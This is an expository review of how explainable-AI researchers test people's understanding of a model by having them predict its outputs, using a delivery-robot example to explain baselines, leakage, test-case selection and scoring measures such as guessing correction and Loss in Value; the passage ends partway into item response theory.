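# Testing whether people understand an AI model by asking them to predict its actions on particular cases

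## What it means to test understanding on a case

One way to test how well a person understands an AI model is to ask them to predict what it will do. The tester picks an input, asks the person how the model will act on it, and compares the answer with what the model does. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who use them, have run such tests on software that sorts film reviews, reads X-rays, plays board games or drives cars. They usually call the method "forward simulation" or "the prediction task", and they call the quantity it measures "simulatability".

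The input is the case (many papers write "instance"): one particular situation on which the model acts. The action is whatever the model does there, whether that is a label, an answer, a move or a route. The person who predicts is the test-taker, although in some recent studies a language model stands in for the person. The test-taker may first receive an explanation, which here means any material that conveys how the model behaves, such as a list of the words that counted most towards a decision or a plain statement of rules. Simulatability is then the accuracy of the predictions. On a test of n cases, writing M(x) for the model's action on case x and p(x) for the test-taker's prediction,

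simulatability = (number of cases where p(x) = M(x)) / n

A prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong. If the model calls a hostile film review positive, the correct prediction is "positive". But a good model is usually right, so someone who knows only the task can predict most of its outputs. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) trained a neural network to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and it was correct on about 81% of the reviews they held back for testing. A reader who judged every review correctly but knew nothing about the network would have predicted about 81% of its outputs. Only the remaining fifth or so could distinguish someone who understands the network from someone who understands film reviews. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) suspect that language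 models used in place of human test-takers mainly solve the classification task themselves, since adding explanations changed their predictions little.

### A robot and a mud square

In an invented example, a delivery robot crosses a grid of squares and always takes the lowest-scoring route to its destination. Each step adds 1 point, a mud square adds 3 more, and passing a charger subtracts 3, but only once.

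In the mud case, the map has two routes. One takes four steps and crosses a single mud square, which adds a penalty of 3, for a total of 7. The other goes around the mud in six dry steps, for a total of 6. The robot takes the six-step route. A test-taker who thinks the robot takes the shortest route will predict the four-step path, and the tester will mark the prediction wrong.

The test-taker gets the same mark even if the four-step path would have been the better way to deliver, for example because the customer is in a hurry and the mud does no harm. The robot's designers could fairly ask whether it should penalize mud so heavily, but the test-taker only has to know that it does.

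### From a property of models to a test of people

Simulatability, in an older sense that is still used, is a property of the model alone. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, suggested that for a model to be fully understood, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers set in training) and work through every calculation behind the output in reasonable time. He distinguished this from decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to make intuitive sense by itself.

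Lipton distinguished two versions of "reasonable time". One concerns the size of the whole model, and the other concerns the amount of computation needed for a single output. A decision tree, which sorts a case by a chain of yes-or-no questions, can have thousands of branches even though any one case passes through only a dozen. The robot's rules are short, but a large map has too many routes for a person to compare by hand. Lipton concluded that no family of models is interpretable merely by its type, because an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Engineers still design to his criterion. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can inspect the whole tree at once.

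A model can be simulatable in this sense without anyone being tested on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) turned simulation into an experiment in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They complained that researchers tended to assume they would know interpretability when they saw it, and they sorted the possible evidence by how close it comes to real use. At one end, experts do their actual work with the system. At the other, no people take part, and a formal measure such as the model's sparsity replaces their judgement. Simulation tasks fall between the two because they test real people on simplified tasks. In forward simulation, a person is given an explanation and an input and has to say what the model will output, "regardless of the true output".

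The change of definition widened the range of models that could pass, because a person may predict a model's behaviour well without being able to carry out any of its calculations. But the result now depends on who takes the test and what they have seen, as well as on the model. Hase and Bansal use the newer sense, calling a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs.

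Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed counterfactual simulation, and here the meaning has shifted. In their version, people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and have to name a change that would turn the output into a different one. For the mud case, the tester would reveal that the robot took the six-step route and ask what would have sent it the other way. Several replies are correct. Drying out the mud brings the short route down to 4. A charger on the short route also brings it to 4, and two more steps on the dry route raise that one to 8. Open questions like this draw out a good deal of knowledge, but someone has to check every inventive reply. Hase and Bansal turned the task round because their version was easier to run at scale. The tester makes the change, and the test-taker predicts what the model will do now. After seeing the robot go round the mud, the test-taker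 learns that the mud has dried and has to say which way it goes. (It takes the four-step route, at 4 against 6.)

Most later work follows this second form. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for example, a language model answers a question about a passage of text, and the predictor must predict how the same model will answer a different question about the same passage. The predictor tries once with the passage, the first question and its answer, and once more with an explanation of that answer added. The gain from the explanation is the difference in accuracy between the two attempts. Gain is easily confused with simulatability, since some authors, such as Poché and colleagues, define simulatability as the degree to which explanations help. But a system can be easy to predict without explanations producing any gain, as with a thermostat, which anyone can predict without having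 it explained.

In a forward test, the test-taker sees a new case but not the model's action, so they must rely on what they already know about the model. In a counterfactual test, they see the model's action on one case and must work out which features of the case mattered.

### Knowing and feeling that one knows

Asking people whether they understand the robot is much easier than testing them, but less reliable, because they can be wrong about their own understanding. Someone who has watched the robot for a week on dry ground, with no chargers around, has seen it take the shortest route every time. They would sincerely say they understand it, but they would predict the wrong route in the mud case.

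*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and distinguished subjective understanding, which people report about themselves, usually in a questionnaire after the task, from objective understanding, which they demonstrate on a task that requires it. Forward simulation is among the most prominent of these tasks. Across the studies, explanations tended to raise subjective understanding, but their effect on objective understanding was mixed. If this pattern holds, a developer who relies on questionnaires will approve many explanations that don't help people predict what the model will do.

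One likely cause of this gap is what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, in which lay people overrate their grasp of complicated systems until they have to use it. In one of the reviewed studies, Chromik and colleagues found the same illusion with AI explanations. Participants consistently lowered their ratings of their own understanding after having to apply it. By contrast, when Cheng and colleagues, in another reviewed study, showed people the inner workings of an algorithm, their objective understanding rose but their own sense of understanding did not change significantly.

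Hase and Bansal checked, response by response, whether higher ratings of an explanation went with more accurate predictions. While their test-takers were predicting the network's output on altered inputs, they also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". A rise in the rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for tables of personal data. Both ranges include zero, though Hase and Bansal note that they have not ruled out a link, and the ranges do allow for a modest one. But even at the top of either range, a one-point rise in the rating would go with only about five more percentage points of accuracy, which is too little for the rating to replace the test.

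### The prediction task among other measures

Prediction is one of many ways to get at what a person believes about a system. The fullest list comes from the psychologist Robert Hoffman and his co-workers. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, and the later journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), cover six things that one might measure: the quality of the explanation as judged by independent researchers, the user's satisfaction with it, the user's mental model of the system, their curiosity, their trust and reliance, and how well person and system perform together. Satisfaction, in this scheme, is the degree to which users feel that they understand. The prediction task belongs under mental models, the beliefs a person holds about how the system works, where it is one of eleven methods. Five of them, applied to the robot, would look like this:

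| Method | What the person does | Drawback noted by Hoffman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction task | Names the route that the robot will take on a given map | The tester needs a clear rationale for choosing the cases |
| Thinking aloud | Works through a map and voices each thought | Transcripts take a long time to analyse |
| Nearest neighbour | Picks the account of the robot closest to their own belief | People can overestimate how well they understand |
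| Glitch detector | Looks for errors in an account of the robot | Someone has to build the errors in |
| Diagramming | Draws how steps, mud, chargers and routes relate | Drawing can take time |

Hoffman and colleagues value the prediction task as a "quick window" into a test-taker's mental model, but they do not think it is enough alone. They recommend that test-takers also say how confident they are and explain each prediction in their own words, which takes up some of the time that the method saves. They also advise using more than one method, because results on one task may not match results on another. In one experiment they cite, people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict it better. They also cite an early experiment in which people ran a simulated industrial process well even though their understanding of it was limited and partly false.

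Some researchers have followed this advice. In *GANterfactual*, a study of explanations for a model that detects pneumonia, participants predicted the model's decisions on X-ray images, then described what they thought it based those decisions on and filled in the satisfaction scale. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, participants predicted a self-driving car's actions before and after an explanation and rated their confidence in each prediction.

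### Why a single score is hard to interpret

A test-taker's score depends heavily on which cases they saw. Dodge and Burnett (2020), in *Position*, looked again at an experiment in which four groups, each with a different treatment, predicted an AI agent's choice among four options at 14 points in a game. Nearly everyone was right at the fifth point, including people who had received no explanation, and nearly everyone was wrong at the fourth, whatever treatment they had received. Blind guessing would have scored 25%, so a result near zero suggests that people probably shared a false expectation about what the agent would do. An average over the 14 points hides this, along with much of any difference the explanations made. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, attribute part of the problem to marking predictions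 as simply right or wrong, and finer marking would help.

It would not remove the difficulty, which arises even in the small mud case. One test-taker predicts the four-step route because they don't know that mud adds a penalty. Another knows about the penalty but thinks it is 1, which would make the short route total 5, against 6 for the other route. A third knows every rule but missed the mud square on the map. All three make the same wrong prediction. A fourth predicts correctly, but only because they wrongly believe that the robot never enters mud.

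Cases that involve more rules leave more room for this. On a test where mud decides ten of the routes and chargers decide the other ten, a person who knows only about mud and a person who knows only about chargers may both score 50%. They need different lessons, but the tester can't tell from the score who needs which. Breaking complex cases into smaller cases, or into the separate pieces of knowledge each one requires, lets the tester ask about mud and chargers separately.

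## Designing the test: which cases to use and what to show

People can predict a model's actions correctly without understanding the model. They may have guessed, remembered the case from the lesson, found the answer in the explanation, or done the model's task themselves. A tester can guard against each by choosing what to measure before the lesson, which cases to teach with, which to test on, and what people can see while they answer.

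### Measuring before teaching

The mud case has two routes, so someone who has never heard of the robot will pick the right one about half the time. If people who have read an explanation are right on 70% of cases like this, the tester can't credit the explanation for all of their correct answers. Testers usually collect predictions before teaching anything, so that they can measure how much accuracy improved.

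The experiment in *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies* (2020), which used an image classifier, began with a round in which people saw one example image of each class and no explanations. Five rounds with explanations followed. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), people worked through ten cases about mushrooms or wine. On each case, they predicted the AI's output, saw an explanation, predicted again, and then compared their answers with the real output. Alternating the two conditions saves time, but from the second case onwards, people have already read an explanation before they make their first prediction. The baseline probably rises during the session, which would make the gain from explanations look smaller than it is.

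Practice can make explanations seem more helpful than they are. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, people studied 16 cases, made predictions, studied the same 16 cases with explanations added, and predicted again. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but some of it could come from studying the cases a second time. Researchers could measure the effect of repetition with a control group that studies the cases twice without explanations.

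Another option is to test everyone once and give different groups different explanations, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did. Practice then affects all groups alike, but the groups have to be large because people differ a lot. With 50 people in each group, Baer and colleagues calculated an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points, and many explanations may have smaller effects.

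### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of forward simulation, people see the explanation while they predict, which makes the task trivial with many kinds of explanation. LIME, a widely used method that estimates how much each word or feature pushed the model towards its decision, also reports the probability of that decision. Anyone who reads that a review is 91% likely to be classified as positive can predict the output without understanding the model, a problem called leakage. For the robot, "it goes round because the mud adds too many points" gives away the route, while "each mud square adds 3 points" still requires the test-taker to add up the points.

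The simplest remedy is to teach with one set of cases and test on another, which also stops people from answering from memory. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same cases for both. A counterfactual test also avoids the problem, because the explanation covers the original case and people predict the altered one. Testers can also remove the answer from the explanation. In *Rules or Weights?*, the researchers hid the explanation's prediction. When they showed a decision tree, they did not highlight the case's path through it, so people had to trace it themselves.

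Sometimes the answer is too entangled with the explanation to cut out, particularly when a language model writes the explanation in ordinary sentences. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) offers a statistical correction for this. A language model acts as the test-taker and first tries to predict each output from the explanation alone, without seeing the input. If it succeeds, the case counts as leaking. The gain is then worked out separately for the two groups of cases, and the two results count equally:

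adjusted gain = (gain on leaking cases + gain on non-leaking cases) / 2

Suppose that 80 of 100 cases leak and that the test-taker predicts 60% of each group correctly without explanations. With explanations, it gets all 80 leaking cases right, a gain of 40 percentage points, and 13 of the other 20 instead of 12, a gain of 5 points. The plain gain over all 100 cases is 33 points, while the adjusted gain, which is the average of the two groups' gains, is 22.5 points.

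That is better, but 20 of the 22.5 points still come from cases where the explanation leaked, and the 5-point gain on the others comes from one extra correct prediction. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) relays a similar warning that frequent leakage can overwhelm the correction. Reporting the two gains separately would be safer. As *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* points out, an explanation that leaks can still be a good one. It may name the decision and also give the real reasons for it, but the test can't show whether anyone used the reasons.

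### Choosing the test cases

If a model is right 90% of the time, a person who always predicts the correct answer to the task will match the model on about 90% of randomly chosen cases. The same person will score 50% if the tester instead picks 50 cases that the model gets right and 50 that it gets wrong.

Balancing also makes real knowledge easier to see. Suppose a second person does everything the first one does but also foresees three in ten of the model's mistakes:

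| Test set of 100 cases | Always gives the correct answer | Also foresees 3 in 10 mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Model right on 90, wrong on 10 | 90% | 93% |
| Model right on 50, wrong on 50 | 50% | 65% |

The second person knows exactly as much in both rows, but their lead grows from 3 points to 15.

However, a score on a balanced set doesn't measure how often someone would predict the model correctly in everyday use. The tester can estimate this by scoring the two halves separately and weighting the scores by how often the model succeeds and fails. The second person predicts all the successes and 30% of the failures, so their estimated accuracy is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 30% = 93%. It also seems fair to tell people that the set is balanced, as Hase and Bansal did, since they may otherwise reasonably assume that the model is usually right.

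Balancing works less well when language models make the predictions. Poché and colleagues gave language models a description of the task and the names of the classes, but no examples of the classifier's behaviour. On several balanced datasets, the language models still matched the classifier on more than 70% of cases. Always giving the correct label would have scored 50%, so 70% means matching at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Presumably both misclassified the same misleading texts. Tests with balanced sets therefore still need a baseline.

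Instructions to predict the model's answer may help people more than they help language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, told human participants to predict "the robot's answer" and not to give their own. When Poché and colleagues told language models to simulate the classifier, the models' scores generally fell.

Researchers can also hide the class names. If the options are "Class 0" and "Class 1" instead of "surgeon" and "dentist", the test-taker can't answer just by recognising a surgeon's biography. But leakage can still occur if an explanation reveals the names. Poché and colleagues tested a sham explanation that only matched each anonymous class to its real name, such as "Class 0" to "surgeon". It conveyed nothing about how the classifier works, yet it outscored every real concept-based explanation they tested, which describe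 a model's workings through concepts people can understand. Removing the exact names from explanations wouldn't be enough, since a synonym or a description could reveal the same link. They recommend including such a sham in any test of this kind to measure how much of a score leakage alone could produce. They also recommend unfamiliar or difficult tasks, where the test-taker can't rely on prior knowledge. Their language models were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might behave differently.

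The cases should also be balanced to guard against other shortcuts. If most changes in a counterfactual test don't affect the action, people can do well by always answering "same as before". In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) chose cases so that half the model's original answers were "yes", half its answers after the change were "yes", and its answer changed half the time. Someone who always said "yes", or always said "same as before", would have scored 50%.

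Their changes were small, for instance moving one input from −85 to −89 and leaving the other alone. Closely related cases like these are useful when the action may flip, but otherwise they mostly test memory. If people learn that the robot goes round the mud on one map and then see the same map with an extra dry square in a far corner, they only have to repeat what they saw. But if the new map has a staircase and the lesson never covered stairs, a wrong prediction is little evidence of how well the lesson worked.

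Computer-generated changes can also make a case too unlike real inputs. One of Hase and Bansal's altered film reviews read "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". They defend such cases by saying that the model will do something with them and that they want to cover everything it might do. This is reasonable if the tester cares about strange inputs, but a person might predict the model well on real reviews and still not know what it would do with this one.

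All groups should predict the same cases, because some are much harder to predict than others. In *Sequential Explanations*, everyone saw the same set of images in every round, and the researchers never revealed the classifier's answers for those images, so people couldn't learn them. With one fixed set, though, the result depends more on which cases are in it.

### What people can see during the test

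Hiding the explanation during the test prevents people from copying from it, but it also tests their memory, so someone who understood the explanation may fail because they forgot it. Hase and Bansal's participants could not look back at the 16 cases they had studied, and some reported struggling to remember what they had learned. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) raises this problem when discussing why none of the explanations clearly helped people in the forward test on film reviews.

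Whether to hide the robot's rules during the test depends on what the tester wants to know. A pedestrian who meets the robot has to rely on memory, while an engineer who plans its routes can consult the rules.

Baer and colleagues showed people the explanation without giving away the answer. Their 200 participants saw wavy curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each curve was a random line with a bump (Class A) or a dip (Class B) added somewhere along it. A coloured band marked the part of the curve that had decided the classification, but the band looked the same for both classes, so people still had to look at the curve under it and work out the rule. They could hardly do this without the band, because the random line had many bumps and dips of its own. No prior knowledge about the curves could help them.

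Everyone practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. For one group, the band covered exactly the right stretch. For the other three, the researchers shifted the band so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped that stretch. Average accuracy was 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% respectively, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference between the first two groups was inconclusive, but the two groups with the least accurate bands did clearly worse than the first. Even with a perfect band, many people scored close to 50%, while others did very well. The researchers did not use a real AI, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation was, but the percentages may not carry over to explanations of real models.

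Slack and colleagues showed people the whole model. They asked 1,000 people to run three kinds of model by hand on made-up data: a decision tree, a logistic regression (which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results) and a small neural network. The data had no real-world meaning, so nobody could rely on knowledge of the subject. For the tree, people followed a diagram. For the other two, they filled in a worksheet that required only arithmetic. They then had to say what the model would do if one input changed slightly. This "what if" question came with their earlier calculations but no blanks for new ones. The results for the 930 people who passed an attention check and said that they had tried fully were as follows:

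| Model | Ran it correctly | Answered "what if" correctly | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

People took noticeably longer to run the neural network than the other models, in some cases more than half an hour. Slack and colleagues also counted the operations (comparisons and arithmetic steps) that each case required. In one of their examples, a decision tree needs 17 operations for one input and 32 for another that follows a longer path. People took longer as the number of operations rose, but their accuracy clearly fell only for the decision trees.

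People answered the "what if" questions much faster than they ran the models. Slack and colleagues take this to mean that they reasoned from their earlier work instead of starting the calculation again. That is plausible for the tree, but the 54% for the neural network is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, which is also quick. A mistake in the first calculation could also have made the second answer wrong. The page gave people everything they needed to run the models, so the low scores may reflect trouble with the arithmetic or the instructions more than a failure to understand the model. Slack and colleagues suspect that some participants did not understand the two worksheet tasks.

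Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, showed people the output as well. In this verification task, people see an input, a set of rules and an output, and say whether the output follows from the input and the rules. One set of questions was about what imaginary aliens eat. For example, the rules might state that coughing means it is windy, and that on a windy weekend the alien wants fruit and grains. If the alien is coughing at the weekend and the system recommends fruit and grains, the correct answer is "yes". Another set had the same structure but was about medicines. The recommendation fitted the rules half the time.

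The researchers recruited 600 people and analysed the results of the 452 who did well enough on practice questions. Each extra line of rules added 3 to 4 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly. Each newly defined concept, such as "windy", added about 8 seconds in the food questions and 5 in the medicine questions. Accuracy hardly changed, but the researchers had excluded people who did poorly in practice and told the rest to put accuracy before speed, so any extra difficulty was likely to show up in response times. Response times can therefore show which explanations are harder to use even when nearly everyone answers correctly.

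Verifying a route is easier than predicting one. A test-taker given the robot's rules and a proposed route only has to check whether the route follows the rules, and will be right half the time by guessing. If they have to pick the route from five options, they will guess correctly only a fifth of the time. More importantly, verification tests whether people can apply rules they are shown. Someone could do this flawlessly and have no idea what the robot will do when they can no longer see the rules, or even whether the robot follows those rules at all.

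### Questions that the explanation cannot settle

People can also read more into an explanation than it contains. Suppose the test-taker has learned that mud adds a penalty, but not how large it is. The robot would go through the mud if the penalty were 1 and around it if the penalty were 3, so the correct answer from what the test-taker knows is "cannot be determined". If the only options are the two routes, someone who assumes a heavy penalty will be marked correct when the robot does go around, and the tester will never learn about the assumption.

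*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested how often people make such assumptions. The study showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts disease risk. For each explanation, people judged whether two statements were true, false or impossible to infer from it. The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other. One explanation was a chart of how the prediction changes as two measurements vary, such as glucose level and body mass index. The chart shows whether raising glucose to a given level would change the prediction. It doesn't show whether glucose and body mass index matter more than the other five measurements, though people could easily think it does.

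On statements that the explanations settled, 85% of people were right with this chart, 68% with a bar chart of each measurement's overall importance, 53% with a counterfactual explanation (the smallest change that would reverse the prediction) and 50% with the model itself, written out in full. On statements that the explanations left open, people did best with the counterfactual explanation, but only 39% were right, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three options. The two charts that people understood best were also among the explanations from which they most often drew unsupported conclusions. With the bar chart and the written-out model, people who wrongly thought they could infer an answer were more confident than those who saw that they couldn't.

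Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people for *Explanation Navigator* and found that giving them more explanations often didn't correct their original misreading. They then built a chatbot that points out when a question goes beyond what an explanation can support, and tried it in an experiment with 316 people. Participants were tested on new cases without the chatbot, so they had to rely on what they had learned from it. Those who had used it were significantly better at recognising questions that the explanation couldn't answer.

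In that test, "cannot tell from this explanation" was the right answer to six of the ten questions. Someone who chose it every time would have scored 60% overall despite getting every answerable question wrong. The researchers also scored the two kinds of question separately, so the overall score did not mislead them. Anyone who runs a test with a "cannot be determined" option should do the same.

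Offering "cannot be determined" as an answer is compatible with Hase and Bansal's reason for making people predict on every case. If people can skip the cases they are unsure about, an explanation that covers only a handful of cases can look better than it is. Someone who answers "cannot be determined" can still be wrong, unlike someone who skips the question. A tester can also ask two questions about each case, one about what the robot will do and one about whether the explanation gives enough information to determine that. The first always has a definite answer, because the robot will take some route. With the second, the tester can identify people who chose the six-step route only because they had assumed a heavy penalty.

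## Scoring predictions: right, wrong and nearly right

Most researchers score a prediction test by counting correct answers. Before their experiment began, Baer and colleagues committed to judging it by each person's share of correct predictions. This share is easy to understand, but it includes lucky guesses and gives no credit for near misses.

### Correcting for guesses

Suppose that a test-taker knows what the model will do on a fraction k of the cases and guesses on the rest, with a probability c of guessing right. Their share of correct predictions, p, will be about k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives the usual correction for guessing:

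k = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Baer and colleagues used two classes, so c is 0.5. People scored 69.0% with perfectly placed bands, which the correction reduces to 38%, and 52.5% with the least accurate bands, which it reduces to 5%.

Examiners often correct for guessing by subtracting a fraction of the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones, as Frary describes in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*. If people must predict which of five routes the model will take on each map, every wrong prediction loses them a quarter of a point, and blind guessing earns nothing on average.

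Correcting scores for guessing matters when comparing tests that offer different numbers of options. Someone who predicts the route correctly on 62.5% of maps with two routes and someone who does so on 40% of maps with five routes both have a corrected score of 25%. The correction doesn't change the ranking of people who took the same test.

Few people either know the answer or guess blindly, though. *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* lists partial knowledge and the ability to rule out options among the things that weaken the model behind the correction. A test-taker who can always rule out three of the robot's five routes and tosses a coin between the other two will be right about half the time. Their corrected score is then 37.5%, as if they knew that share of the answers, although they never knew one for certain. A shared false belief can also push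 the corrected score below zero. At one point in Dodge and Burnett's game, nearly everyone was wrong about which of four options the agent would choose, which gives a corrected score close to −33%.

Researchers can use the same formula to measure gain, with accuracy before the explanation in place of chance. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) calls the result the normalized simulatability gain:

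normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation can be scored by the share of people's prediction errors it removes. If accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, the score is 0.2. If it rises from 80% to 90%, the score is 0.5, because the explanation removed half of the remaining errors. The score becomes unstable when people already predict well without the explanation. At a baseline of 95%, a chance change of one percentage point in accuracy with the explanation changes the score by 0.2.

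Physics teachers use the same ratio to compare test scores from before and after a course, and Stewart and Stewart (2010) found that guessing hardly affects it. In the simple model above, guessing has no effect, because correcting both accuracies for guessing divides the top and bottom of the fraction by 1 − c, which cancels out.

### Measuring how wrong a prediction is

A person may understand a game-playing agent fairly well and still rarely predict its exact move on a board with 36 squares. Koujalgi and colleagues give the extreme example of StarCraft, in which one AI agent had about 10²⁶ legal actions at each step. When nearly every prediction is wrong, all groups of participants score close to zero, and a tester may conclude that two explanations are equally good when one is better. Koujalgi and colleagues instead measure how far each prediction was from the agent's choice, using the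 values the agent assigned to its options.

Suppose that the mud case has a third route of ten dry steps, which costs 10 points. The robot still takes the six-step route, but the two wrong predictions are no longer equally wrong:

| Predicted route | Cost | Right or wrong | Loss in Value | Loss in Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six dry steps | 6 | Right | 0 | 0 |
| Four steps, one through mud | 7 | Wrong | 1 | 1 |
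| Ten dry steps | 10 | Wrong | 4 | 2 |

Loss in Value is the difference between what the model thinks its own choice is worth and what it thinks the predicted action is worth:

Loss in Value = V(chosen action) − V(predicted action)

The robot picks the route with the lowest cost, so a route's value is the negative of its cost. Predicting the mud route gives a loss of −6 − (−7) = 1, and predicting the ten-step route gives a loss of −6 − (−10) = 4. If two routes tied for the lowest cost, the robot would pick one arbitrarily, and someone who predicted the other would have a loss of 0.

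Loss in Rank uses only the order of the options, with the best ranked 1:

Loss in Rank = R(predicted action) − R(chosen action)

Scoring by rank suits models whose values have no clear meaning, but it ignores how far apart the options are. In one game that Koujalgi and colleagues analysed, the agent valued its four options at 31, −28, −284 and −313 points. The gap between the first and second options was 59 points and the gap between the second and third was 256, yet each counts as one rank. A coarser version groups the ranks into letter grades. On the 36-square board, predicting any of the agent's top four choices earns an A, any of the next four a B, and anything below sixteenth place an F.

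The third measure compares two whole rankings. One is the model's ranking of its actions. The other usually comes from a group of test-takers, with the action that most of them predicted at the top and actions that nobody predicted left out. Koujalgi and colleagues adapted an existing measure called rank-biased overlap, which checks how far the top of one list agrees with the top of the other. Let s be the length of the shorter list and k the length of the longer one. The agreement at depth d is

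A(d) = (number of actions in the top d of both lists) / min(d, s)

and the score is

A(k) × pᵏ + ((1 − p) / p) × [A(1) × p + A(2) × p² + … + A(k) × pᵏ]

Here p is a number between 0 and 1 that the tester chooses, and lower values give more weight to the top of the lists. Suppose seven of ten people predict the mud route and three predict the six-step route. Their list has the robot's first two routes in the wrong order, so A(1) = 0, A(2) = 1 and A(3) = 1. With p = 0.9, they score 0.9. If all ten had predicted the six-step route, they would have scored 1.

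The unmodified measure still divides by d after the shorter list ends, so it would give the seven-to-three group 0.63 and the unanimous, correct group only 0.41. Koujalgi and colleagues noticed the same kind of reversal in their own data and changed the formula to remove it.

All three measures require a model that assigns a value, or at least a rank, to the actions it didn't take. They work for a classifier that gives a probability for each class, but not for a system that outputs only its decision.

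A small loss also doesn't mean that someone nearly understands the model. A test-taker who has never heard of the mud penalty will predict the four-step route and lose 1. Another who knows about the penalty but wrongly believes that the robot keeps as far from mud as it can will predict the ten-step route and lose 4, despite knowing more of the rules. Loss in Value measures how bad the predicted action would be by the robot's own scoring, and that depends on the map. If the short route had a second mud square, the first person would have lost 4 as well.

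### Trying the measures on two games

Koujalgi and colleagues tested their measures on 86 people who had not studied computer science. An AI agent played noughts and crosses on a board of 36 squares, where four in a row wins. The agent valued each square by its estimated chance of winning minus its chance of losing. Seven groups saw different combinations of three charts of these values, and an eighth saw none. Everyone watched the agent play and predicted its next move at four points.

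Ten of the 86 people predicted the right square at the first point, three at the second and three at the third, while about nine in ten did at the fourth. The groups did not differ significantly when answers were marked right or wrong, but they did at the first point on Loss in Rank, which counts how many places the predicted square ranked below the agent's choice. People who had seen two particular charts together averaged 15.4 places, compared with 10.6 for people who had seen no charts. The difference across all eight groups had a p-value of 0.042, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With several predictions and several measures to test, one such result could easily be chance.

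At the second point, 62% of people chose the same wrong square, which the agent ranked among its best four. Almost everyone failed under right-or-wrong marking, but most people got an A under the school grades. The groups were still hard to tell apart because most people in every group had made the same prediction.

The second analysis used the predictions of 124 people in the game that Dodge and Burnett had discussed. The four groups did not differ significantly on either Loss in Value or Loss in Rank, and comparing rankings produced many ties. Koujalgi and colleagues concede it is unclear whether their measures are good enough. Partial credit helps if one group's wrong answers are closer to correct than another's, but it can't separate groups that give the same answers. With only four options, there are also few ways to be nearly right.

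### Finding who went wrong, and when

Loss in Value was more informative in a later experiment with the same kind of board game. Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, compared two versions of a set of explanations. Thirty-four people used the original version, and 35 used a version its developers had redesigned for people who approach unfamiliar technology in different ways. Among other additions, the new version listed the five squares the agent had given the highest values on its previous move. Each person made 17 predictions over three games.

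People who used the redesigned version described the agent's behaviour better in their written answers, but their predictions were no better and may have been worse, with an average loss of 0.126 against 0.113 for the original version (p = 0.089). The difference between the groups varied from move to move, and the list of five squares seems to explain part of this variation. The old list was a good guide to the next one if the game had changed little since the previous move, but misleading if the opponent had just changed it. At the ninth move of the first game, the agent took a square that wasn't on the list. Only 8 of the 35 people with the redesigned version predicted it, compared with 20 of the 34 with the original.

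*Loss in Value* (Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, 2025) re-examined these predictions to see what the measure had added. It reports that the measure showed visible differences between the two versions on six of the 17 moves, while right-or-wrong marking showed a visible difference only on the last move. This seems to overstate the measure's advantage, because 8 out of 35 against 20 out of 34 is a large difference by either method.

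The researchers also split the participants by how they approach technology. One group mostly avoided risks, liked to gather plenty of information first and preferred to learn step by step. The other group had fewer of these habits. At the eleventh move of the first game, the redesign made the cautious group's predictions worse, while the other group did well with both versions. At the eighth move of the second game, the redesign helped only the cautious group. Designers could use such results to decide which explanation to show each group, but a larger experiment would have to confirm them because they rest on visible differences between small groups.

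### Separating ability from difficulty

An average, whether of correct answers or of losses, also depends on how hard the cases were. If one person is right on 50% of a set of difficult maps and another on 73% of a set of easy ones, the first may understand the robot better. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates how able each person is and how difficult each case is at the same time. In its simplest form, the probability that a person with ability θ predicts a case of difficulty b correctly is

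P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

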